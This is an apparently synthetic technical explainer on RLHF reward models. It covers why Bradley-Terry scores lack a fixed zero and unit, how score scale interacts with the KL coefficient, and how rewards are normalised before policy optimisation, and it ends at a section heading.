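# Reward standardisation in RLHF: why reward-model scores have no absolute scale and how they are normalised before policy optimisation

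## How a reward model's score is used to train a language model

Reward standardisation means shifting and rescaling a reward model's scores before a language model trains on them. It is used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to give the answers people prefer when nobody can write down a rule for what makes an answer good. People compare answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The reward model can then score any new answer, and the language model trains to produce answers with high scores. OpenAI used RLHF to train the first ChatGPT.

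*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) splits the method into three steps. Engineers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimise the language model against the reward model. To train InstructGPT, whose method became standard, OpenAI used about 10,000 examples of instructions with good answers for the first step, comparisons of answers to 33,000 prompts for the second, and 31,000 prompts for the third.

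### From comparisons to a score

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution, so its answers to a prompt such as "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue" vary from one try to the next. Engineers sample a few answers and ask a person to pick the best.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early application of RLHF to language models, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked labellers to compare answers rather than score them. In early trials, people had struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, and experiments on synthetic tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful. Labellers saw four answers at a time, so that each reading of the prompt yielded more information. The labels were still noisy. When the researchers did the four-way task themselves, for sentiment and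 for summaries of online posts, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

The reward model is usually a language model with a different last layer. In place of a probability for every possible next token, a small linear layer reduces the network's internal state at the end of the answer to one number, r(x, y), the score of answer y to prompt x. Fitting that number to human choices requires some assumption about how scores and choices are related, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since the 1950s. It gives each item a positive strength p and sets the chance that item 1 beats item 2 at p₁ / (p₁ + p₂). Writing each strength as e raised to the power of a score, and dividing top and bottom by the first strength, gives

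P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the sigmoid. It turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 0.5, so two answers with equal scores are a coin toss. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, which amounts to minimising, over all the comparisons,

loss = −log σ( r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected) ).

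Suppose the reward model scores one explanation of the blue sky 3.2 and another 1.2. The difference is 2, and σ(2) is about 0.88. If the labeller chose the first answer, the loss is 0.13 and the network hardly changes. If the labeller chose the second, the loss is 2.13 and a larger update moves the two scores closer together. Ziegler and colleagues extended this to four-way choices, where the probability of picking an answer is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of e raised to each of the four scores. With two answers, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. As Lambert points out, only differences between scores matter in either version.

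People need not make very many comparisons. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to continue passages from books in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, 5,000 comparisons were enough for people to prefer its continuations to the original model's at least 86% of the time. Once trained, the reward model can score any answer to any prompt without new labels. But the scores become less trustworthy if training moves the language model far from the answers that people compared, and for summarisation the same researchers had to keep collecting labels during training.

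### From a score to an update

In reinforcement learning the model under training is called the policy, and a frozen copy of it from before this stage serves as the reference policy. The policy should earn high scores without wandering too far from the reference, and the standard objective puts both wishes into one expression:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL(policy, reference policy).

The first term is the average score of the policy's own answers. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are. Here it is the average, over answers sampled from the policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference policy. It is zero if the two models are identical and grows as the policy concentrates on answers that the reference policy would seldom give. With natural logarithms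 the unit is the nat, which corresponds to a factor of e, about 2.7, in probability. In one experiment Ziegler and colleagues aimed for a divergence of 8 nats, at which the policy's typical answer is about 3,000 times as probable as it was under the reference policy. The answers were 24 tokens long, so this requires a factor of only about 1.4 per token.

After the penalty, the reward for a single answer is r(x, y) minus β times the log-ratio, so the coefficient β sets how many units of score are subtracted per nat. With β at 0.1, an answer that scores 3.2 and has become 2 nats more probable gets a reward of 3.2 − 0.1 × 2 = 3.0.

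Ziegler and colleagues give several reasons for using the penalty. It keeps some variety in the answers, and it holds the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are valid. In their style tasks, they asked labellers to judge only style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent.

Sampling a word is not differentiable, so RLHF uses a policy gradient to turn rewards into changes in the network's weights. The policy generates an answer, the answer receives a reward, and the update moves the weights in the direction that makes the answer more probable, by an amount proportional to the reward. If the reward is negative, the update makes the answer less probable.

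Updating the model with raw rewards is very noisy. Suppose four explanations of the blue sky score 3.2, 2.0, 1.6 and 1.2. All four scores are positive, so the update pushes each answer's probability up, including the worst one's. Probabilities must add up to one, so over a great many samples the larger pushes outweigh the smaller ones and the poor answers become less likely. With only a few samples, however, the update depends heavily on which answers happened to come up. The remedy is to subtract a number, called a baseline, from each reward first. If the baseline is the mean, 2.0, the four answers get +1.2, 0, −0.4 and −0.8, and the update now favours the best answer and discourages the two worst. A baseline that does not depend on the particular answer reduces the noise without changing the average update. The reward minus the baseline is an estimate of the advantage, which is how much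 better the answer did than expected.

Algorithms differ mostly in how they estimate the expected reward. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm of the early RLHF systems, trains another network, called the value network or critic, to predict at every token how much reward is still to come. The critic is typically another copy of the language model. Each token gets its own advantage, computed from the gap between the critic's prediction and what followed. PPO implementations normally subtract the KL penalty from the reward at each token before this calculation, so the critic learns to predict the score and penalty together. PPO also limits the size of each step. Once an update has moved the ratio of a token's new probability to its probability at sampling outside a narrow band around 1, in the direction the advantage favours, that token stops contributing.

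Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced for mathematical reasoning, keeps the limit on step size but drops the critic. The policy generates a group of answers to the same prompt, often about 16, and the group's mean reward serves as the baseline, as in the example of the four explanations. GRPO subtracts this baseline from each answer's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and assigns the resulting advantage to every token in the answer. Dropping the critic saves considerable memory and computation, because the critic is another large network to store and train. Lambert adds that there is no settled best way to build a critic from a language model. GRPO usually adds the KL penalty to the training loss as a separate term instead of including it in the reward.

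### Rule rewards and current practice

The same training method can use a reward that comes from a program instead of from people. This is called a rule reward, and it might be 1 if the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct and 0 if it is not. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the common form as the sum of a correctness check and a format check. The format matters because the program can only grade an answer it can find, for instance inside a box at the end. This kind of training is often called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

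There is a strong case for using a rule where one is available. The textbook *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out that a program returns the same verdict every time and uses almost no compute, whereas a learned reward is an approximation, and a policy can learn to exploit its errors during training. The book recommends making a task checkable if at all possible, but many tasks are hard to check with a program. A program can run tests on code, but it cannot tell whether an explanation would satisfy a ten-year-old, and even in mathematics the same answer can take many equivalent forms.

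Some current models are trained using only programmatic checks, without a reward model. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) says that no reward model was trained because every reinforcement learning prompt had an unambiguous programmatic check, and adds that a reward model's "noise could dominate the gradient signal". Such runs often omit the KL penalty too. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes training with verifiable and rubric-graded rewards and no KL penalty, and Lambert observes that many adaptations of RLHF code for reasoning turn the penalty off.

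Most large general-purpose training recipes of 2026 combine different sources of reward. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) starts with 21 training environments, including mathematics, code, safety and puzzles, then moves to software repairs that earn a reward only if the tests pass, and ends with a separate RLHF stage. That last stage uses a generative reward model, a language model that reads an answer and writes out a judgement instead of giving only a number. NVIDIA trained it on human preference data, so the reward still depends on people's comparisons. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) similarly uses rule-based checkers for logic, code and instruction following, and a generative model that compares answers with a fixed reference where no check exists. For science and mathematics it uses a model as the checker, which beat a standard answer-matching program by 2.0% on average in the developers'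 tests.

*GLM-5* (2026) explains most clearly why one might combine rules, learned outcome reward models and generative judges. Rules are precise but cover only what can be written as a rule. Learned outcome reward models give steady signals and train efficiently, but the policy can exploit superficial patterns in them. Generative judges are harder to exploit but noisier. *GLM-5* blends the three for general conversation and uses plain right-or-wrong rewards for reasoning.

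Even where tests exist, a pass-or-fail result may be too coarse. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) samples 16 answers to each prompt and discards the groups in which all pass or all fail, since identical rewards leave nothing to learn from. Model graders then compare the solutions within each remaining group, so two passing programs can still earn different rewards. For the larger of its two models, this grading accounted for 12.7% of the cost of reinforcement learning.

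The classic reward model, which outputs a single number, has become less dominant but is still used. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) abandons it and, for tasks that are hard to verify, has the language model under training also act as the judge, using written rubrics. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) trains against a classic reward model from the openly available Skywork family, and notes that most reward models still follow the Bradley-Terry objective. *FLOORA* (2026), a project on architectural floor plans, fits one to architects' rankings of layouts and combines its score with several rule rewards. The rule rewards have known limits, but the learned score can take any value, so the developers normalise it before combining them.

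A rule-based reward of 1 means that the answer was correct or that the tests passed. The reward model gave the explanation of the blue sky a score of 3.2, but no labeller ever assigned a score like that. The engineer must work out what the score means and how to adjust it before training on it.

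## Why preference comparisons do not fix the zero or the unit of the score

A reward-model score, like a temperature, has a zero and a unit. Strictly, only the zero is arbitrary, although people who work with reward models often describe the unit that way too. Comparisons determine the unit, but its size depends on how consistent the labellers were and how long the network trained.

### Adding a number to every score for a prompt

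Take any reward model r and add to its scores a number c(x), the prompt offset. It may differ from one prompt to the next but is the same for all answers to one prompt:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x).

For two answers to the same prompt the offset cancels:

r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = r(x, y₁) + c(x) − r(x, y₂) − c(x) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂).

The Bradley-Terry probability is the sigmoid of this difference, so r and r′ predict the same probability for every comparison. The loss depends only on those probabilities, so it is also the same for both. Raising the blue-sky scores from 3.2 and 1.2 to 103.2 and 101.2 leaves the first answer's chance of winning at 88%. The same holds for four-way choices, because the offset multiplies every e^score in the numerator and denominator by e^c(x), so the factor cancels.

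More labels would not help, since the proof holds for a dataset of any size. In the classical setting, where any item can be compared with any other, a single constraint fixes the zero. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026), for instance, makes the scores sum to zero. RLHF labellers compare answers only within a prompt, so each prompt has its own free additive constant. The comparisons behind InstructGPT therefore left about 33,000 constants undetermined.

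Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned this freedom into a definition. They call two reward functions equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt, which sorts all reward functions into classes. Members of one class give the same preference probabilities and, under the KL-penalised objective, the same optimal policy. Their method, DPO, trains the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, and treats

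β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

as the score, where π is the policy and π_ref the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every class contains a function of this form. To get there from an arbitrary r, one subtracts β log Σ π_ref(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β), a sum over all possible answers that depends only on x. The resulting score does have a meaningful zero: an answer scores 0 if the policy gives it the same probability as the reference policy does. That meaning comes from the choice of formula, however, and the labellers contributed nothing to it.

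Suppose a reward model gives 3.2 to an explanation of the sky and 5.0 to a limerick about a cat. The loss does not justify concluding that the limerick is the better answer. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) reports that its best reward model's scores ranged from −33.5 to 2.65 on RewardBench, a benchmark of prompts that each come with a chosen and a rejected answer. An answer that scored −15 was equally likely to be chosen or rejected.

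### Where the offset comes from

A trained network still outputs definite numbers, so something must set the offset. Write the last layer as r = w · h + b, where h is the network's internal state at the end of the answer, w a vector of weights and b a constant called the bias. For one comparison, the gradient of the loss with respect to w is

−(1 − σ(gap)) (h_chosen − h_rejected),

where the gap is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected one's. The gradient with respect to b is exactly zero, because b cancels in the gap. Training on comparisons therefore leaves b where it started, unless some other term in the loss moves it.

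The weights w start out random. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, follow OpenAI's early summarisation work and draw each weight with a standard deviation of about 1/√d, where d is the number of components in h. If those components are of order 1, the untrained network's scores are also random numbers of order 1. States for different texts usually have much in common, so one random draw of w can shift all the scores up or down together.

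Training then changes w and h to widen the gaps, and because all prompts share the same weights, each change also shifts the scores of answers that were not in the comparison. If labellers tend to favour answers with concrete examples, the network may learn to give higher scores to any answer that contains them. Answers to prompts that invite examples will then score higher overall, even though labellers never compared answers across prompts.

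An offset that arises in this way might contain useful information. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested this in *Poolwise* by measuring how much of the variation in scores lies between prompts rather than between answers to the same prompt. The share was much larger for models than for people. On HelpSteer2, an NVIDIA dataset in which people rated answers from 0 to 4, it was 34% to 64% for six openly available reward models and about zero for the human ratings. On the older HelpSteer dataset, it was 45% to 65% for eighteen models and language-model judges and 26% for the human ratings.

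The offsets still carried some information about quality. The researchers pooled HelpSteer answers to 378 prompts and kept the 30% with the highest raw scores. These answers had an average human rating of 3.20 to 3.33, depending on the reward model, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. The researchers then subtracted from each score the average score of other answers to the same prompt, and selected again. The subtraction preserves every ranking within a prompt, but the average rating of the selected answers fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The largest fall was for a Skywork model trained only on comparisons, with a loss that did not constrain the offsets at all. Shared weights had evidently transferred some knowledge of quality from one prompt to another. This may not hold for other networks or data, so an engineer would have to test it again before relying on it for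 a new reward model.

### The unit is a step in log-odds

Multiplying the scores changes the predicted preference, whereas adding a constant to both does not. Scores of 2 and 1 give the first answer a 73% chance of winning, and so do scores of 102 and 101. Tripling the first pair to 6 and 3 raises the chance to 95%. If 73 out of 100 labellers chose the first answer, the average loss is 0.58 for a gap of 1 and 0.86 for a gap of 3, so the fitting procedure favours the smaller gap.

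Solving the Bradley-Terry formula for the gap gives the unit its interpretation:

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = log( P / (1 − P) ),

where P is the probability that a labeller prefers the first answer. The right-hand side is the log-odds of that preference. Each additional unit multiplies the odds by e, so a gap of 1 corresponds to odds of 2.7 to 1, a gap of 2 to 7.4 to 1, and a gap of 3 to 20 to 1.

This also leads to a strong prediction. If A scores one unit above B and B scores one unit above C, then A must score two units above C and be preferred to it 88% of the time. Real labellers' preferences may not fit this pattern. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states the general condition that exact Bradley-Terry scores exist only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle of comparisons. If they don't, the fitted scores can only approximate the labellers' preferences.

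Even when the model fits, the unit measures how much labellers agree, not how much better one answer is. If two explanations are identical except for a spelling mistake in one, nearly everyone will choose the clean one, and the gap will be large. If one explanation is witty and the other thorough, labellers may care a great deal and still split evenly, which gives a gap of zero. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues, 2025) points out that a binary choice conveys only the direction of a preference. The method uses other evidence of the preference's strength, such as how quickly the labeller decided, and ranks comparisons by it within groups where it is likely to be reliable, such as one labeller's decisions. In simulations with artificial response times, it matched ordinary Bradley-Terry training with 61% to 83% of the data. Under reasonable assumptions, such rankings determine the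 relative sizes of the gaps, but not the zero or the overall unit.

### What stretches and shrinks the unit

The unit of the score depends on how noisy the labellers are. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley-Terry formula from a labeller who perceives the true difference in quality plus random noise with a logistic distribution. If the true difference is d and the noise has scale s, the labeller prefers the better answer with probability σ(d/s). The reward model has no separate parameter for s, so the gap it fits between the two scores is d/s. For a true difference of 2, careful labellers with s = 1 prefer the better answer 88% of the time, which produces a gap of 2. Labellers with twice the noise prefer it 73% of the time, and the fitted gap for the same two answers is 1.

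Without further assumptions, labellers' choices do not show what produced them. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* proves that when labellers attend only partly to the task, many combinations of reward, attention and default habits fit the same comparisons equally well. Bradley-Terry scores can even perfectly fit choices that come from a habitual liking for concise answers or familiar formats. If people judge recipes more consistently than legal advice, one unit of score will also stand for different amounts of quality on the two kinds of prompt.

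When the network ranks every training comparison correctly, every gap is positive, and doubling all the scores lowers the loss. Statisticians call data that can be ranked this way separable. For a single comparison, the loss is 0.127 at a gap of 2, 0.018 at 4 and 0.0003 at 8. There is therefore no best scale, and the scores can grow indefinitely. In practice their growth slows, because the factor 1 − σ(gap) in the gradient shrinks as the gap widens.

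Many preference datasets contain just one final label per pair of answers, so the observed agreement on each pair is 100%, and a large enough table of scores could fit every label with arbitrarily large gaps. A network's gaps stay limited because it has to use the same weights for many pairs, some of which push those weights in opposite directions. If a network gives every pair a gap of the same size and ranks 95% of the training pairs correctly, the loss is lowest at a gap of log 19, about 2.9. If further training raises that accuracy to 99.9%, the best gap rises to 6.9. Memorising the training data therefore widens the gaps and changes the unit of the score, even if the network gets no better at judging new answers.

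The unit therefore depends partly on training length and regularisation. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step, also shrinks the gaps between scores, and stopping early keeps them small. Wang and colleagues trained their comparison models for a single pass over the data because a second pass gave a drastically higher loss on held-out comparisons. Inflated gaps would have that effect, because the loss grows with the size of a mistake. It is 3.05 if the model scores the wrong answer 3 units higher and 6.00 if it scores it 6 units higher. Inflated gaps cannot be the whole explanation, because results on RewardBench also worsened, and stretching the gaps alone leaves rankings unchanged.

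The choice of loss also affects the unit. One popular variant subtracts a margin m from the score gap, with a larger m if the labeller called the preference strong. Wang and colleagues set m to 1 for "slightly better" and 3 for "much better". To reach the same loss on a "much better" pair, a model trained with the margin needs a gap 3 units wider than an ordinary model does. Ordinary and margin versions trained from the same language model both got 91.5% of RewardBench right, so accuracy does not show that the unit has changed.

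The score gap also depends on how the network represents the two answers. The gradient formula above contains h_chosen − h_rejected, the difference between their internal representations. *When Distance Distracts* shows that pairs with similar representations get very weak updates even when the model ranks them wrongly, while pairs that are far apart get disproportionately strong ones. A subtle error in a proof may therefore produce a smaller gap than a difference in style, regardless of how labellers judged it. Rescaling the updates to correct for distance improved accuracy by more than 5% on the reasoning part of RewardBench, where many pairs differ only in detail.

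### The same recipe with four random seeds

Huang and colleagues provide the clearest measurement of how weakly comparisons constrain the zero. They reproduced OpenAI's experiments on summarising Reddit posts, using language models of three sizes. At each size they trained the reward model four times on the same comparisons, changing only the random seed. The table gives their results on held-out comparisons, with ± showing the standard deviation over the four seeds.

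| Parameters | Mean score | Spread of scores | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.1 ± 0.9 | 1.66 ± 0.09 | 0.628 ± 0.002 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.9 ± 2.4 | 1.36 ± 0.21 | 0.669 ± 0.003 |
| 6.9 billion | 4.8 ± 1.5 | 1.91 ± 0.08 | 0.689 ± 0.004 |

Accuracy barely changes between seeds, but the mean score varies by a unit or more. For the middle size, the mean score varies more between seeds (2.4) than the scores of individual summaries vary within one reward model (1.36). A typical summary could easily get a positive score from one reward model and a negative score from another that is equally accurate.

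The spread of the scores varies much less between seeds, by about 5% for the smallest and largest models and 15% for the middle one. The theory predicts this because the data constrain the unit but not the zero. But the spread is 40% larger for the largest model than for the middle one, so the unit differs between models even when the labels are the same. The spread is an imperfect measure of the unit because it also includes differences between prompts.

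After training, Huang and colleagues set the bias of the last layer so that human-written reference summaries score 0 on average. They do not specify whether they computed the means in the table before or after this step, but it was probably before. If it was after, the average held-out summary would score 4.8 units above the average human reference under the largest model, which corresponds to winning more than 99% of comparisons. Even the best policy they later trained won only nearly 80% of comparisons against the references, with GPT-3.5 as the judge. If the means do come from after the correction, the problem is worse, because a zero set on one collection of summaries did not hold on another.

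To check the formula against the same experiments, the researchers grouped held-out comparisons by score gap and plotted how often the reward model agreed with the labeller, next to the curve σ(gap) that a perfectly calibrated model would follow. Accuracy rose with the gap, but the models were "still under-calibrated", so a gap of 2 could not be relied on to mean 88% agreement. The researchers suspect the cause was the variety of the held-out data, which included 241 different pairings of summary sources, compared with 47 in training. For the smallest model, accuracy ranged from 51% on one batch of labels to 77% on another.

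Labellers had also recorded how sure they were, on a scale from 1 to 9. The largest model agreed with them 80% of the time at 1, 59% at 4, 58% at 6 and 77% at 9. The scale probably ran from a strong preference for one summary to a strong preference for the other, since the table has no entry for 5 and the figures are nearly symmetrical around it. Huang and colleagues instead read 1 as very low confidence and found the high accuracy there puzzling. If the scale did run between opposite preferences, labels near the middle are close to random and those at the ends are fairly reliable, yet the standard loss gives them all the same weight. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) advises adding a separate calibration step for uses that need real probabilities, such as deciding whether an answer is safe to release.

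### Training on ratings instead

A regression reward model is trained on absolute ratings instead of comparisons, so the rating scale fixes the zero and unit of its scores. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes regression models whose last layer outputs one number for each rated attribute, such as correctness or verbosity. Training minimises the squared difference between these numbers and the annotators' ratings. Adding 100 to the scores of an accurate model therefore raises its loss by about 10,000, and doubling them raises it too.

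Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split this loss into its parts. For a group of answers to one prompt, the average squared error equals the error within the group plus

(mean score − mean rating)².

The second term provides the information about c(x) that comparisons lack. To test its value, language models were trained on HelpSteer ratings in three ways: with the correct mean ratings, with the means shuffled between prompts, and without the second term. Each model then selected the top 30% of answers pooled over 1,123 new prompts. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model trained on correct means selected answers rated 0.118 points higher than the model without the term did, and 0.111 points higher than the model trained on shuffled means did. The correct means thus improved selection across prompts, which comparisons leave undetermined, but slightly reduced accuracy in ranking answers within a prompt,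 from 76.1% without the term to 75.3%.

The meaning of the resulting scale depends on the rating form. In HelpSteer2, 4 stands for perfectly helpful, 3 for mostly helpful and 0 for not helpful. Wang and colleagues report that a regression model's predictions typically stay between 0 and 4, and they recommend such models for filtering data with a fixed threshold. The unit is one step on the form. Squared error treats the step from 0 to 1 as equal to the step from 3 to 4, though annotators may not have used them that way. The steps are also coarse. When annotators compared two answers with the same helpfulness rating side by side, they still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases.

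It is unclear whether a rating of 4 means the same for a limerick as for a tax question. Average ratings in HelpSteer2 barely differ between prompts, perhaps because annotators judged each answer by what its prompt allowed, or because the answers were about equally good for every prompt. Three of the six reward models that *Poolwise* examined had been trained on ratings, but their scores still varied far more between prompts than the HelpSteer2 ratings did. Score thresholds also transfer poorly between datasets. For five of the six models, a threshold that kept 30% of the answers on half of HelpSteer kept 26% to 35% on the other half but 46% to 60% on HelpSteer2. Some of that increase may reflect better answers, since the two datasets differ in where the answers came from as well as in who rated them and how.

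Good-or-bad labels also fix the zero. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, point out that a model trained to predict such labels one answer at a time learns the log-odds that the answer is good, so a score of 0 means even odds. A single score is therefore meaningful without a second answer for comparison, but the unit is still a step in log-odds and still sensitive to noise and overfitting.

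A reward model can have an absolute scale without being less accurate. In the HelpSteer2 experiments, the best regression model scored 93.0% on RewardBench, and the best model trained only on comparisons scored 92.7%. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues then trained the regression model further on comparisons and extrapolated the change in its weights, which raised its accuracy to 94.1%. The regression model had predicted ratings between 0 and 4, but training on comparisons did not keep the scores in that range, and the final model's scores ran from −33.5 to 2.65. The researchers used this model to train their best policy, trying KL coefficients of 0.1 and 0.01 and finding that 0.01 did better.

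## What shifting and rescaling the reward do to KL-regularised training

The KL coefficient β is measured in score per nat, so the value of 0.01 that worked best for Wang and colleagues would be a stricter or looser penalty if the reward model's scores had a different spread. The policy that maximises score minus penalty has a simple formula, which shows how shifting or rescaling the scores affects training.

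### The best policy under a KL penalty

Fix a prompt x and multiply the reference policy's probability for each answer by e^(r/β). The results no longer add up to one, so divide each by their sum:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β).

The sum runs over all possible answers. To check that no other policy does better, take logarithms and solve for the score:

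r(x, y) = β log Z(x) + β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ).

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, substitute this into the training objective. The terms containing π_ref cancel, which leaves

E[r] − β KL(π, π_ref) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π, π*).

The first term on the right does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive and is zero only if π equals π*, so π* is the optimum. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gets the same result by setting the derivative with respect to each answer's probability to zero while constraining the probabilities to sum to one.

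Physicists know this formula as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, with β as the temperature. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), control theorists had derived it for KL penalties by 2007, and language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

For two answers to the same prompt, Z(x) cancels:

π*(y₁ | x) / π*(y₂ | x) = [ π_ref(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x) ] × e^((r₁ − r₂)/β).

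If the reference policy gives equal probability to the two explanations of the blue sky, which score 3.2 and 1.2, the optimum at β = 1 makes the first 7.4 times as likely as the second. The odds that a labeller prefers the first are also 7.4 to 1. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) sets out both the Bradley-Terry model and the optimum, and combining them shows that, for any β, the ratio is the labeller's odds raised to the power 1/β. At β = 0.5 the ratio is 55, and at β = 0.1 it is about 485 million. Answers with equal scores keep the proportions they had under the reference policy.

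### A shift cancels, and a change of unit acts like a change of β

Adding a prompt offset c(x) to the scores multiplies every term π_ref e^(r/β) and Z(x) by e^(c(x)/β), so π* stays the same. The result also holds for a network that cannot represent π* exactly, because the offset adds the same amount to every policy's average score on that prompt and so cannot change which policy maximises the KL-regularised objective.

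Now multiply all the scores by a positive number a. For any policy,

E[a r] − β KL = a ( E[r] − (β/a) KL ).

The factor outside the brackets does not change the ranking of policies, so tripling the scores has the same effect on the optimum as dividing β by three. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) uses this to remove a parameter, dividing the objective by the reward scale a so that a and the KL coefficient λ appear only as the ratio λ/a.

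Normalisation usually divides the scores. Subtracting m from each score, dividing by s and training with coefficient β gives the same optimum as training on the raw scores with coefficient βs, the effective KL coefficient. The scores of the middle and largest reward models from Huang and colleagues have spreads of 1.36 and 1.91, so dividing by these spreads and training with β = 0.05 would give effective coefficients of 0.068 and 0.096. Huang and colleagues used 0.05 on scores that they had shifted but not rescaled, so the penalty, relative to the spread of the scores, was 40% stronger at the middle size than at the largest.

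In a simulation from *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026), an algorithm repeatedly chose among five options with random rewards between 0 and 1, and the reference policy chose uniformly. With a KL coefficient of 0.5, the learned policy stayed close to uniform. As the coefficient fell to 0.1 and 0.02, the policy approached always picking the best option. Multiplying the rewards by 25 while keeping the coefficient at 0.5 would change the optimal policy in the same way as lowering the coefficient to 0.02.

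Training in several rounds has a similar effect. If each round uses the previous round's policy as its reference, each multiplies the probabilities by e^(r/β) again, up to normalisation. After m rounds the policy is proportional to π_ref e^(mr/β), so *Potential emergence in LLM agents* treats round m as a single optimisation with β/m. Resetting the reference policy partway through training therefore weakens the KL penalty even if β stays the same.

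These equivalences hold only for linear changes. A non-linear transformation such as a sigmoid rescales some reward gaps more than others, so no single change of β can reproduce its effect.

### How many nats a given spread costs

To put numbers on the effect, suppose that the scores of the reference policy's answers to a prompt follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The optimum multiplies the density at score r by e^(r/β). Completing the square gives another Gaussian with the same standard deviation and a mean of μ + σ²/β. The KL divergence between two Gaussians with equal spread is the squared distance between their means divided by 2σ², which here is

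KL(π*, π_ref) = σ² / (2β²).

This is also the divergence between the two policies, because the ratio of an answer's probabilities under them depends only on its score.

| Spread σ | β | Rise in mean score | Rise in standard deviations | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 nats |
| 3 | 0.5 | 18 | 6 | 18 nats |
| 3 | 1.5 | 6 | 2 | 2 nats |

Tripling the spread of the rewards multiplies the KL by nine, and tripling β as well restores the original 2 nats. In the first and third rows, the optimum's average answer is about as good as the best 2% of the reference policy's answers. In the second row, it is about as good as the best one in a billion. Labellers never saw answers like that, so there is little reason to trust the reward model's scores for them.

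Eliminating β from the two formulas shows that the mean score rises by σ√(2K), where K is the KL divergence. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that no policy can achieve a larger rise for the same K in a model with Gaussian rewards.

They also checked how close real scores are to Gaussian. For each of four prompts, they sampled 8,192 answers from a small language model and scored them with a 70-billion-parameter reward model. All four distributions had a longer tail of low scores than of high ones. Skewness, which is 0 for a Gaussian, ranged from −0.22 to −0.75. Scores for the prompt about motivational stories were the most skewed and also had heavy tails, with an excess kurtosis of 1.19 (0 for a Gaussian).

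Whether such departures matter depends on β. With skewness g, the rise in the mean becomes

σ²/β + g σ³/(2β²) + further terms.

At β = 2σ, a skewness of −0.75 lowers the predicted rise by 19%. At β = σ/2, as in the first and third rows of the table, the same term would lower it by 75%. The further terms are also large at that β, so the Gaussian formula is only a rough guide.

When β is large, the Gaussian formula for the KL can also work for rewards that are far from Gaussian. In *Restoring the Sweet Spot*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) analyse a standardised 0/1 reward and find a KL of 1/(2β²) to leading order, whatever the share of correct answers, which matches the Gaussian result for σ = 1. They measure the divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference to the optimum, but the leading terms agree. The formula fails at small β, because the KL from the optimum to the reference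 has a ceiling when the reward is 0/1.

Sampling many answers from the reference policy and weighting each by e^(r/β) gives an estimate of the optimal policy without assuming a distribution of scores. Ziegler et al. and Aouad et al. both used this method. It estimates the expected score and KL for any β before training starts, but it cannot measure large KLs, because the estimate from a pool of 8,192 answers cannot exceed log 8,192, about 9 nats.

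Training runs may also stop well short of the optimum. Ziegler and colleagues found a significant gap after two million sampled continuations, although longer training largely closed it. For the smallest model in Huang and colleagues' experiments, with a spread of 1.66 and β = 0.05, the Gaussian formula puts the optimum at about 550 nats and 55 units above the starting score. The highest scores on held-out summaries were about 8, and the two runs that moved furthest ended at around 50 and 85 nats. At such a small β, the formula does not predict where a run ends, which depends on the run's length and learning rate as well as on β.

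### Why a harmless shift can still disturb training

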